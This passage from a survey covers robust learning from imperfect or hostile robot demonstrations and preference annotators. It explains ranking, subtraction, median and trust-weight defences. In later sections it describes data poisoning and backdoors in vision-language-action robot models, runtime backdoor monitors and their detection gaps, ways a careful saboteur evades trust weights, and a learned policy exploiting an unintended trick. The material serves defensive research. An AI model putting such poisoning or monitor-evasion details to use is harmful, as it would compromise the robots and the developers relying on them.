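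A hostile person could exploit the practice tasks by pretending to think the steering is reversed when parking in the bays. They could then pass off every later collision as a mistake. If they instead parked correctly in every bay and then hit the shelf, they would reveal their intent, because the learner would already know that they understand the steering.

### Writing the goal in by hand

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, assume that the operator wants to move the robot's gripper in a straight line to a known target, rather than inferring the operator's goal. Their method scores each movement by the angle between its direction and the direction of the target. With a threshold of 60°, a movement straight at the target gets a confidence score of nearly 1, one that is 30° off gets 0.5, and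 one more than 60° off counts as noise and gets 0.

Bu and colleagues compare two ways to use the scores. One filters out the noise, so it has no effect on what the robot learns. The other penalises the robot for behaving like the noise, with the reward

$$r=2\left(w-\alpha\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_E}\right),$$

where w is the movement's confidence score, α is the average score in the data, and ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the robot and the demonstrators make the movement. If α is 0.6 and the robot makes a movement exactly as often as the demonstrators did, the reward is 0.8 for a movement with a score of 1 and −1.2 for noise.

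In a simulated grasping task, penalising noise raised the success rate by an average of 40.3 percentage points over the same learning method without scores, while filtering with scores raised it by 30.1 points. Penalising also made the robot less clumsy. The operators had been told not to touch the table, and in 100 attempts the robot touched it eight times after penalising, compared with 17 after filtering. Poor demonstrations can thus be more useful as examples of what to avoid than if they are discarded, provided the scores are accurate. With a threshold of only 10°, some good movements counted as noise, and penalising them did harm.

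Assuming a straight line would be dangerous for the cart. If the target lies behind the shelf, a worker who drives straight into the shelf gets a perfect score, while one who makes a wide detour may be more than 60° off and count as noise. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with obstacles.

### Asking someone to rank the demonstrations

A developer who cannot write down the goal may still be able to say which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. It fits a reward function r_θ to the ranking by minimising

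$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(i,j)}\log\sigma\big(G_j-G_i\big),$$

where G_i is the sum of the rewards that r_θ gives to the situations in demonstration i, σ is the logistic function, and the sum covers every pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the total reward of each demonstration. T-REX then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as possible.

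Suppose three cart runs have five, three and one collisions, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward of −1 per collision gives totals of −5, −3 and −1, which fit the ranking with a loss of about 0.27. A reward of +1 per collision gives a loss of about 8.27. The learner therefore picks a negative reward, under which the best policy has no collisions, even though every demonstrated run had at least one.

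Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each, recorded from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, and in four of those it scored more than twice as high. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, compared with 13,235. T-REX's scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of three training runs.

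A high score also doesn't prove that T-REX learned the right goal. In Q\*bert, it scored about 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its learned reward predicted the real score poorly. The policy had learned a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that none of the demonstrations contained.

T-REX, trained on demonstrations from human novices, beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, where players must navigate mazes and balance several aims.

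In all these tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also had MTurk workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, using the most common of six answers for each pair. These rankings were between 59% and 88% accurate, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, a racing game, the rankings were least accurate, and T-REX's score fell from 587 with the true ranking to nearly 0. But in Beam Rider, where the rankings were only 63% accurate, T-REX did slightly better than with the true ranking, so it matters which pairs the rankers get wrong.

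Brown and colleagues also tried ordering demonstrations by when the program produced them during its training, assuming that later attempts are better. On most of the simulated movement tasks, this worked about as well as using the true ranking. The approach relies on much the same assumption as Ramponi and colleagues' method, so if a demonstrator practised crashing, both methods would treat crashing as the goal.

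T-REX learns its goal from whoever ranks the demonstrations, although Brown and colleagues describe it as inferring the demonstrator's intention. If the worker wants to hit the shelf and an honest supervisor ranks the runs, T-REX learns to avoid the shelf. If the worker is honest but the supervisor reverses the ranking, a reward of +1 per collision now has the loss of 0.27, and the robot learns to crash as often as possible. The developer therefore has to trust the ranker instead of the demonstrator, though the ranker doesn't need to be able to do the task.

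### Learning from marked mistakes

Collecting a few clear examples of what to avoid may be easier than ranking a large dataset. Sources include crash recordings from cars and toxic chatbot answers that users report to the developer. In *SafeDICE* (Jang and colleagues, 2023), the learner has a small set of demonstrations marked as undesirable and a large unmarked set that mixes good and bad behaviour. It estimates how often each combination of situation and action would occur without the undesirable behaviour, and learns a policy that imitates the remaining behaviour.

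The principle is subtraction. Let d_U and d_N give how often each kind of behaviour occurs in the unmarked and the undesirable data. If undesirable behaviour makes up a share α of the unmarked data, the remainder is

$$d_{\text{rest}}=\frac{d_U-\alpha d_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 60% of the unmarked cart runs pass the shelf safely, 30% hit it, and 10% drive over a power cable. If the marked runs show only collisions with the shelf and α is 0.3, subtraction removes all the collisions. Safe runs then make up 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, of what remains. But runs that drive over the cable also rise, from 10% to about 14%, because nobody marked them as mistakes.

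Gaps in the marked examples seem to matter in practice. Jang and colleagues report that their method, SafeDICE, kept within its safety limits without earning less reward. But *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE broke the limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to marked examples that did not adequately cover the unsafe behaviour. In the same comparison, FISOR, a method that receives the true cost of every action, kept within the limit on 34 tasks but earned noticeably less reward. *DexDICE* presents a rival method, so its choice of tests may not be neutral.

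*UNIQ* (2024) trains a policy to be as different as possible from the undesirable behaviour, instead of subtracting that behaviour. This reverses ordinary imitation, which trains a policy to be similar to the demonstrations. Difference alone is a poor guide to what the robot should do, since a cart that spins on the spot avoids the shelf without doing its task. UNIQ also trains on unmarked data, which can show what people do instead. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines undesirable demonstrations with expert ones.

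Newer methods need less precise labels. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) lets people label a whole run as risky, because rating the risk of each moment can be difficult. *OSIL* (2026) allows for runs that are unsafe to different degrees, whereas SafeDICE treats behaviour as either acceptable or not.

All these methods depend on the person or device that marks behavior as undesirable. A crash recorder's data is hard to dispute, but a hostile user can report a chatbot's good answers as toxic. If someone marked the safe cart runs as undesirable, subtracting them with α = 0.6 would leave a dataset in which 75% of the runs hit the shelf.

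The marks also don't record why something went wrong. A novice and a saboteur who hit the same shelf produce the same crash recording, and the learner avoids copying either. This is often enough for the robot to behave well. A trusted supervisor would rank the collision last whatever caused it, and some defences against hostile demonstrators work without inferring their intentions.

Intent matters more when the developer must decide whether to retrain or dismiss the worker, and whether to trust the worker's demonstrations of tasks that nobody has checked. None of these methods can determine intent from the recordings alone. Reddy and colleagues come closest, but they have to assume that the person was trying to succeed during the practice tasks.

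A developer could also tell the worker that the steering is reversed and see whether the collisions stop. A worker who was trying to avoid the shelf should soon stop hitting it. A saboteur might stop too, to avoid being caught, so stopping would not clear the worker. If the collisions continued after the worker had clearly understood the explanation, lack of skill would be much harder to believe.

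## What protects a learner from demonstrators who mean harm?

Honest mistakes tend to point in different directions, so many of them cancel out in a large dataset. Hostile demonstrators can make all their errors in the same direction and choose the situations in which to make them.

Suppose nine drivers take the same bend, where the right steering angle is 10°, and seven steer at 10°. If the other two are careless and steer at 100° and −80°, the average of the nine is still 10°. If the two are hostile and both steer at −80°, the average is −10°. A policy that minimises squared error learns this average, so it would turn the wrong way, at an angle that none of the drivers chose. The median, the middle value when the angles are sorted, is 10° in both cases.

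With five hostile drivers out of nine, the median is −80°, worse than the average of −40°. No other way of combining the nine angles can fix this, because the data would look the same if the five were honest and the four hostile. Defences that use only the data therefore rely on the honest-majority assumption, that reliable sources outweigh hostile ones in the data.

A hostile minority can still have some effect. If the seven honest drivers steer at 4°, 6°, 8°, 10°, 12°, 14° and 16°, their median is 10°, and two hostile drivers at −80° move it to 8°. A more extreme angle would not move it further.

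How large the majority has to be depends on how the errors are spread. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that can ask an unreliable expert what to do in each situation it reaches. The expert errs with probability η, and no single action receives more than a share ρ of the errors. The right action therefore leads any wrong one by at least 1 − η(1 + ρ), and the number of rounds of questions that the learner needs is proportional to

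$$\frac{1}{\big(1-\eta(1+\rho)\big)^2}.$$

When 40% of answers are wrong, a learner needs about eight times as many questions to identify the correct action if every error is the same wrong action as it does if the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong actions. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the correct action's lead over the most common wrong action, which is 25 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second. The lead disappears at 50% errors in the first case and at 91% in the second. This analysis assumes the same error rate in every situation, but a hostile demonstrator can be accurate in most situations and wrong in a few.

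### Replacing the average with a median

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the median to behavioural cloning. In its model, an expert supplies all the records, then an attacker picks any share ε of them, less than half, and changes them to anything. Each record is a single situation and action, so the limit is on the share of data changed rather than the number of people, and a demonstrator who records twice as much has twice the influence.

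The method divides the records at random into batches and calculates a policy's average cloning loss, ℓ_j(π), in each batch j. It then looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big),$$

where π′ is a rival policy. The difference is positive if the rival fits batch j better. Training repeats these steps:

1. Divide the records into new random batches.
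2. Calculate the difference for every batch, and find the batch with the median difference.
3. Adjust π to reduce the difference on that batch, and adjust π′ to increase it.

If most batches are clean, no rival should be much better than the expert's own policy on the median batch.

One bad record can spoil a batch, so each batch may contain at most 1/(3ε) records, where ε is the share of records that are corrupt. If 10% are corrupt, the limit is three. A dataset of 60,000 records then has 20,000 batches, and its 6,000 bad records can spoil at most 6,000 of them. Larger batches can make the median useless. If we divide the first nine steering angles into three batches of three, and the two hostile angles fall into different batches, the batch averages are −20°, −20° and 10°. Their median, −20°, is worse than the plain average. Since a batch needs at least one record, a developer can follow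 the rule only if at most a third of the records are corrupt, although Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any share below one half.

The theorem bounds the average distance between the learned policy and the expert's policy π_E:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big\lVert\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big\rVert_{TV}^2=O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau\right).$$

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions, and it is averaged over the situations the expert visits. N is the number of records, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the expert's, and δ controls the chance that the bound fails. The first term shrinks with more data, as it does for ordinary cloning on clean data. The second term, τ, is the value of the objective at the end of training. Part of τ is proportional to ε, so more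 data from the same sources would not remove that part.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots with up to 20% of the records corrupted. It nearly matched the expert, while ordinary cloning did very badly. With 15% corrupted, ordinary cloning fell short of the expert even with 80,000 records. The new method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as cloning on clean data. But the corrupted actions were random or randomly set to one of the two extremes, whereas a real saboteur could coordinate them.

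The model also leaves out what happens after a bad action. Once a demonstrator steers off the road, the rest of the recording starts from a place the expert would never have visited. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if an expert errs with probability η at each of H steps, the number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^(H+2). With a 10% error rate and 50 steps, that factor is about 240. The number grows much more slowly if the learner can ask about the situations it reaches itself.

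### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, judge whole demonstrations. Their method gives each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1, and uses entropy to measure how uncertain a policy is:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in situation s, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The method solves

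$$\min_{w}\max_{\pi}\;\sum_d w_d\sum_s \tilde p(s,d)\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)),\qquad \sum_d w_d=M,$$

where p̃(s,d) is how often situation s occurs in demonstration d, and M is the minimum number of demonstrations that the developer is willing to trust. For any given weights, the inner step finds the most uncertain policy that still matches the weighted demonstrations on a list of features, such as how often they turn left at a fork. The outer step chooses the weights that make this policy as certain as possible.

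Suppose two drivers turn left at the fork, one turns right, and the method keeps M = 2 of them. If it keeps the two left-turners, the policy always turns left and its entropy is 0. If it keeps one driver of each kind, the policy turns left half the time and its entropy is 0.69. The method chooses the pair with the lower entropy, so it drops the right-turner.

However, if two hostile drivers both turn right, keeping only those two also gives an entropy of 0, so entropy alone doesn't favor the honest pair. M must therefore be larger than the number of hostile demonstrations that agree with each other. It also can't be larger than the number of good demonstrations, or the method would have to include some hostile ones. Both conditions can hold only if the good demonstrations outnumber the hostile ones that agree.

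Random demonstrations are easier to exclude because they do not agree with each other. In a five-by-five grid with two correct demonstrations and three random ones, the method gave the random ones no weight, and the resulting policy was 92% accurate. With two correct demonstrations and one hostile one, it again excluded the hostile one, and accuracy was 83%.

Hussein and colleagues also tested the method on two standard control tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a jointed pendulum, with some hostile demonstrations that reversed the expert's actions. The method maintained its performance while hostile demonstrations were a minority. Once they outnumbered the correct ones, it and all the methods it was compared with did little better than acting at random.

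### Collusion and duplicate accounts

In both methods, hostile demonstrators who coordinate are more dangerous than the same number acting separately. A single saboteur with eight accounts can act as such a group and outnumber seven honest drivers. This is a realistic worry because there is a black market in accounts for AI-training work.

A developer can verify contributors' identities and limit how much data each verified person supplies. This is practical for a team of paid teleoperators but much harder for a project open to the public, and harder still for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings. Routine quality checks can't replace these measures. For example, *AXIS* (2026), which crowdsources robot demonstrations through web browsers, rejects damaged files, physically implausible jumps and failed attempts, but a skilled saboteur can avoid all three.

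### Comparing demonstrations with a trusted set

A developer who has checked some demonstrations does not need most of the rest to be honest. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) uses the checked demonstrations to recover the sound parts of damaged ones. The method also requires data on how much reward each part earned.

1. Cut each demonstration into two or three equal parts.
2. Measure how much each part overlaps with the situations and actions in the trusted demonstrations, and how far its path is from theirs. The distance is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back.
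3. Use a classifier to accept or reject the part, based on these two measurements.
4. Accept a rejected part anyway if it earned nearly as much reward as the trusted ones.
5. Train a separate policy for each stage of the task on the trusted and accepted parts, and run these policies in order.

Dasgupta tested this on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game, after altering 30%, 60% or 90% of 1,000 demonstrations. Ordinary cloning still scored between 265 and 275 with 30% altered, but between −549 and 218 with 60% or 90% altered. When the method cut demonstrations in two, it scored between 261 and 277 in every case.

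Most of the method's score probably comes from the trusted set. In 12 of the 18 tests where at least 60% of the demonstrations were altered, the method rejected both halves and scored exactly 268.76 each time, presumably because only the trusted data remained. In the other six, it kept one half and scored 270 on average. Keeping half of the demonstrations therefore added almost nothing in this game, though it might help if the trusted set were too small to learn from.

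The results also show that a defence can easily discard good but unusual demonstrations. The classifier judged 75% of whole demonstrations and 69% of half demonstrations correctly. It accepted under 10% of the altered material, so most of its errors were rejections of good material. With 30% of the demonstrations altered, leaving out step 4 would have discarded about half of the usable material when there were two parts, and between 50% and 90% when there were three. The final score would have changed by only 1% to 3%, because enough good data remained. However, step 4 can let in harmful behaviour that the reward does not measure, such as putting bleach in the fridge.

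Discarding data is riskier when there is little of it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares two filters meant to remove demonstrations paired with the wrong written instruction, an error that can occur without hostile intent. On a small real-robot dataset, one filter raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while the other lowered it to 67.5%. The paper explains that filtering can remove examples of basic movements that the robot still needs.

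Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, keep every demonstration but change how much each one counts. They train a classifier to distinguish a trusted reference set from the main dataset. If d(τ) is the classifier's probability that demonstration τ comes from the reference set, its weight is

$$w(\tau)=\frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)},$$

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. With a perfect classifier, the fraction tells us how many times as common a demonstration is among clean data as in the whole mixture. When five of the nine drivers are hostile, this is 9/4 = 2.25 for an honest driver and 0 for a hostile one, so their weights are 2 and 0.001. The weighted average of the steering angles is 9.9°, even though most of the drivers are hostile.

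On four simulated walking robots, this method kept over 80% of its performance with up to 60% of the data contaminated. Ordinary cloning lost about 0.8 percentage points for each point of contamination, which would leave it at 52% when 60% of the data is contaminated. However, the contaminated actions contained random noise, which is much easier to recognise than a deliberate error at one carefully chosen moment. Pandian and Baheri also report good results with every training demonstration contaminated, which is difficult to explain because no clean demonstrations would be left to receive more weight.

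Their reference set contained 20% of the expert's demonstrations, which is a lot to check by hand. A trusted set also gives a lot of influence to the people who record and check it, so a saboteur among them could do more harm than one contributing to the main dataset. If these people all do the task the same way, good alternatives will look suspicious.

### Harm confined to rare situations

Hostile demonstrations can be a small minority of a dataset and still be the majority for a particular situation. Suppose a saboteur supplies ten of 1,000 driving demonstrations. All ten include a level crossing, but only two of the honest ones do. The saboteur can drive perfectly everywhere else, and the hostile demonstrations will still make up 83% of the evidence about level crossings, despite being only 1% of the dataset.

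Liu and colleagues' guarantee offers little protection here because it covers only the average error across situations. If the crossing accounts for 0.1% of the situations the expert visits, a policy that is completely wrong there adds only 0.001 to that average. Hussein and colleagues' method could remove honest drivers instead of malicious ones, since dropping two honest demonstrations is the quickest way to end the disagreement at the crossing.

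*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that replacing five of 500 demonstrations, or 1%, was enough to compromise a large robot model.

A trusted set helps only if it covers the rare situation. If one demonstration in 1,000 includes a level crossing, a random trusted set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 3,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Recording trusted demonstrations of level crossings specifically would take less time, but someone must first realise that crossings matter.

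Developers may also lack access to the original data, because many now start from a vision-language-action model that someone else has trained. Such a model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) adds that defences applied during training often require too much computation for a developer who is only adapting the model. Several defences from 2026 therefore monitor the finished model while the robot is working. They look for backdoors, which cause harmful behaviour only when a particular trigger is present.

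*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean runs to learn the normal pattern of the model's internal uncertainty. When the pattern becomes abnormal, the system covers small areas of the camera image. If covering one area restores the normal pattern, the system fills that area in before the robot acts. This reduced the average success rate of one type of attack from 100% to 7.0% over four sets of simulated tasks. Without an attack, the robot's success rate changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers confined to a small part of the image.

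*TMT* (2026) presents another monitor, which learns from harmless runs how the model represents its inputs and how those representations usually change from one network layer to the next. The table compares the two monitors on seven simulated tasks that neither was trained on.

| Effect of the attack | Attacks TMT detected | TMT's false alarms | Attacks TrustVLA detected | TrustVLA's false alarms |
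|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| Opens the gripper at the wrong time | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The second attack is the hardest to recognise from the robot's movements, because each movement may be normal and only the goal is wrong. At its false-alarm rate for this attack, TMT would interrupt about one harmless run in twelve. On a real robot arm, TMT detected every attack of this type without a false alarm, but the test covered only two unfamiliar tasks, with 30 runs each.

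TMT's developers ran this comparison after the fact, so it may favour their monitor. TMT also has to catch an attack on a familiar task first, because it uses that attack to choose which layer to monitor. Without this step, it detected only 15.2% of the gripper attacks on unfamiliar tasks.

The same paper reports an attempt to repair a compromised model by training a copy to act the same with and without the trigger. With the trigger present, success at the original tasks rose from 0.4% or less to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The training requires paired observations with and without the trigger, so a developer can use it only after someone has identified the trigger.

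## How can preference labels be weighted by who gave them?

Developers usually fit a reward model by giving every comparison the same weight, whether it came from a careful annotator, someone clicking at random or a saboteur. If the data record who made each comparison, a learner can estimate each annotator's reliability along with the reward scores. It can also reverse the labels of someone who always picks the worse answer.

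### Two ways to extend the Bradley–Terry model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items such as documents and images from comparisons made by online workers. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator k a probability q_k of reporting the true preference. If item i's score exceeds item j's by Δ, the annotator picks i with probability

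$$P_k(i\succ j)=q_k\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The other approach multiplies the score difference by a trust weight α_k, which can be negative:

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta).$$

For a score difference of 2, trust weights of 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. In Crowd-BT, q values of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same probabilities. An annotator with a trust weight of 0, or a q of 0.5, is equally likely to give either answer whatever the scores are, so that annotator's labels don't affect the scores.

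Between these extremes, the models describe different kinds of error. With a score difference of 2, a Crowd-BT q of 0.8 and a trust weight of 0.5 both predict that the annotator will pick the better item about 73% of the time. With a difference of 10, Crowd-BT predicts 80% and the trust weight predicts 99%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who misclick or misread the question, which can happen even when the answer is obvious, while trust weights suit those who struggle to see small differences.

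The choice between a trust weight and Crowd-BT also affects how much one mistaken label can distort the scores. Suppose one answer's learned score is 10 points higher than the other's, and an annotator picks the lower-scoring answer. With a trust weight of 1, this label pulls the two scores together almost as strongly as any single label can. In Crowd-BT with a q of 0.9, the pull is close to zero, because q already allows for one label in ten being wrong.

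Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that estimating a weight for each annotator gives more precise scores than weighting everyone equally, provided that annotators differ and there is plenty of data. They allow only positive weights. Suppose two annotators with weights of 2 and 0.5 make equally many comparisons between two similar items. To tell which item is better, a learner that ignores the weights needs about 36% more comparisons than one that uses the correct weights. The theorem assumes that people's errors follow the model, so it doesn't cover misclicks.

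### Learning whom to trust, ignore or reverse

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses signed trust weights to train robots, with a method called TriTrust-PBRL (TTP). PBRL is preference-based reinforcement learning, which here means RLHF with short recordings of a robot's behaviour. Annotators compare the recordings in pairs, and the learner keeps asking them to compare new ones made with its latest policy. Crowd-BT gives each item on a fixed list its own score, which would not work here because new recordings keep arriving. TTP trains a neural network to give a reward to each moment of a recording τ, and adds these up to get the total reward R(τ).

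Let ΔR be the reward of recording τ_i minus that of τ_j, and let y be 1 if annotator k prefers τ_i and 0 if the annotator prefers τ_j. TTP fits the reward network and all the trust weights together by minimising

$$L=-\sum_k\sum_{(i,j)\in D_k}\Big[y\log\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)\big)\Big],$$

where D_k contains annotator k's comparisons. If every trust weight is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient for one annotator's trust weight is

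$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_k}=\sum_{(i,j)\in D_k}\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)-y\big]\,\Delta R.$$

Suppose an annotator's trust weight is 0 and the reward model currently scores τ_i 2 points above τ_j. If the annotator prefers τ_j, the weight's gradient is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = +1. Training moves the weight against its gradient, so it falls below zero. If the annotator prefers τ_i, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and the weight rises.

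A reliable annotator mostly agrees with a sound reward model, so the annotator's weight rises until the predicted rate of agreement matches the actual rate. The weight settles at 1 for an annotator who agrees on 88% of pairs with this gap, and at −1 for a hostile annotator who agrees on only 12%.

Someone who answers at random agrees half the time, so the gradients average to zero when the weight is 0. If the weight rises to 0.5, each agreement gives a gradient of −0.54 and each disagreement gives +1.46. The average is +0.46, which pushes the weight back towards zero.

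A negative weight also makes the reward model learn the opposite of the annotator's stated preference. When ΔR is 0 and a hostile annotator with a weight of −1 prefers τ_j, the label raises τ_i's reward by the same amount as a reliable annotator's label preferring τ_i.

Hosseini and colleagues had to modify the basic loss to make training stable. The trust weight of a perfectly consistent annotator can grow without limit, so TTP maps every weight into the range from −1 to 1 and then divides it by the largest absolute value among them. All the weights start at the same small positive number, so the division sets every annotator's starting weight to 1.

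Random annotators were another problem, because their weights take time to shrink. TTP therefore multiplies each label's effect on the reward model by

$$w_k=\frac{K\,|\tilde\alpha_k|}{\sum_{k'}|\tilde\alpha_{k'}|},$$

where K is the number of annotators and α̃_k is the weight after squeezing. Suppose four annotators have squeezed weights of 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.2. The first three get a multiplier of 1.23 and the fourth gets 0.31. When the reward gap is near zero, the fourth annotator's labels then have a sixteenth of the others' effect on the reward model, rather than a quarter. The hostile annotator's labels keep their full effect because the multiplier ignores the sign.

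### Why the learner could get everything backwards

TTP's loss depends only on the product of the trust weight and the reward difference. If the learner reverses the sign of every reward and every trust weight, each product stays the same, so the reversed solution fits the data equally well. For example, three annotators with a weight of 1 and one with −1 give the same probabilities at a reward difference of 2 as three with −1 and one with 1 at a difference of −2. More comparisons can't settle which solution is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal of a person's goal and planner works in the same way.

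If the annotators were judging how well a robot opens a door, the reversed solution would train the policy to do whatever the reliable annotators liked least, and the learner would treat those annotators as hostile.

TTP avoids this by starting with a reward model that gives everything a reward of zero. Because the trust weights are equal and the rewards don't differ, the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which each annotator counts equally. If three reliable annotators and one hostile one judge similar pairs, the rewards move in the direction the three prefer. The trust weights then begin to separate, and the hostile annotator's weight turns negative.

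Starting from large random rewards removes this protection. Suppose the initial reward model scores the worse recording 2 points higher than the better one. The reliable annotators disagree with it, so their trust weights fall, while the hostile annotator's weight rises. The reward model then learns from the reversed labels of the reliable majority, which pushes the worse recording's score even further ahead.

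Hosseini and colleagues measured how often each starting point led to the right orientation, using artificial recordings and simulated annotators whose true preferences they knew. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated with the true reward above 0.5. The table gives results from 200 runs for each group of annotators.

| Annotators | Correct, starting from large random rewards | Correct, starting from zero |
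|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 62.5% | 0% |

A further experiment covered all 66 possible combinations of reliable, random and hostile annotators in a group of ten. When reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, starting with all rewards at zero gave the right orientation in about 99% of runs, compared with about 57% when starting from large random rewards. When the two sides were equal in number, the orientation was right about half the time. This is the honest-majority assumption again, except that random annotators hardly count towards either side, so four reliable annotators can outweigh three hostile ones even if the other three guess.

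The initial reward difference doesn't have to be exactly zero. TTP still found the right orientation at least 92% of the time in every group with a reliable majority when the typical difference was up to 0.5, which is roughly what an ordinary neural network starts with. The failures in the middle column of the table came from a typical initial difference of about 1.4.

A developer who doubts that most annotators are reliable needs evidence from outside the data. For Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with q = 1 for everyone and fitting the scores first if most annotators are good. Otherwise, they suggest setting each person's initial q using a few questions with known answers.

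A few trusted comparisons could also settle the learned reward's orientation after training, much as an expert's answers did in Pan and colleagues' method. Suppose someone the developer trusts makes three comparisons and each time picks the recording that the learned reward scores 2 points higher. Those choices are about 400 times as likely if the reward's orientation is correct as they are if it is reversed. Hosseini and colleagues mention such external anchors only as future work.

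The vote also works only if the annotators' judgements are linked. Suppose Ana compares only recordings of a robot opening doors and Ben compares only recordings of it sweeping. If every recording had its own score, the learner could reverse Ben's trust weight and all the sweeping scores without changing how well the scores fit Ana's labels. Hosseini and colleagues therefore prove their main theorem, that the only possible reversal is of all the weights and scores together, for annotators linked by shared comparisons. In their experiments, the annotators share no comparisons and are linked only because one network scores all the recordings. The theorem does not cover that case, although the method worked in it.

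### How well trust weights worked on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues tested TTP on four simulated control tasks with simulated annotators. On three, they compared it with three other methods. PEBBLE, on which TTP is built, treats all labels alike. RIME is designed to identify individual comparisons that are likely to be wrong, and MCP creates additional training examples from existing comparisons to dilute the wrong ones. Each group had four annotators, one of whom was hostile in the main test.

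The hardest task was Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. With one hostile annotator, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TTP, and the success rates of PEBBLE and MCP stayed close to zero. On Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, TTP scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the other methods, scored 570. On the third task, which was opening a door, TTP kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

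When an annotator who guessed replaced the hostile one, all the methods learned something and TTP's lead was much smaller. This is consistent with most of its advantage coming from reversing hostile labels. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unequal, because RIME and MCP were designed for scattered errors and do not use information about who gave each label.

Hosseini and colleagues used the fourth task, Walker-Walk, to vary the number of comparisons and the mix of annotators in each group of five. They did not test RIME or MCP on this task. With 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators and three random ones produced a policy that scored 263. Replacing one random annotator with a hostile one, whose labels TTP could reverse, raised the score to 533. The same change helped in three of the four pairs of groups that they could compare, but the advantage had largely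 disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The only direct comparison of the two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model uses the same task. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and one hostile one, TTP scored about 950. A version that used q, as Crowd-BT does, levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700. This result favours trust weights, but the simulated annotators made most of their errors on close calls, as the trust-weight model assumes. If they had misclicked at the same rate on every question, q might have done better.

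A more serious limitation is that TTP gives each person a single trust weight. In another simulation, it gave a weight of about zero to an annotator who reversed half of the labels at random, and a slightly positive weight to one who reversed a quarter. A careful saboteur would reverse far fewer. Suppose an annotator agrees with the true reward on 88% of pairs whose rewards differ by 2, except on one topic that makes up 2% of the questions, where the annotator reverses every answer. Overall agreement falls only to about 87%, so the trust weight is still about 0.93, and the learner gives the reversed answers almost full weight. By contrast, an annotator who honestly wants the opposite of everyone else gets a negative weight.

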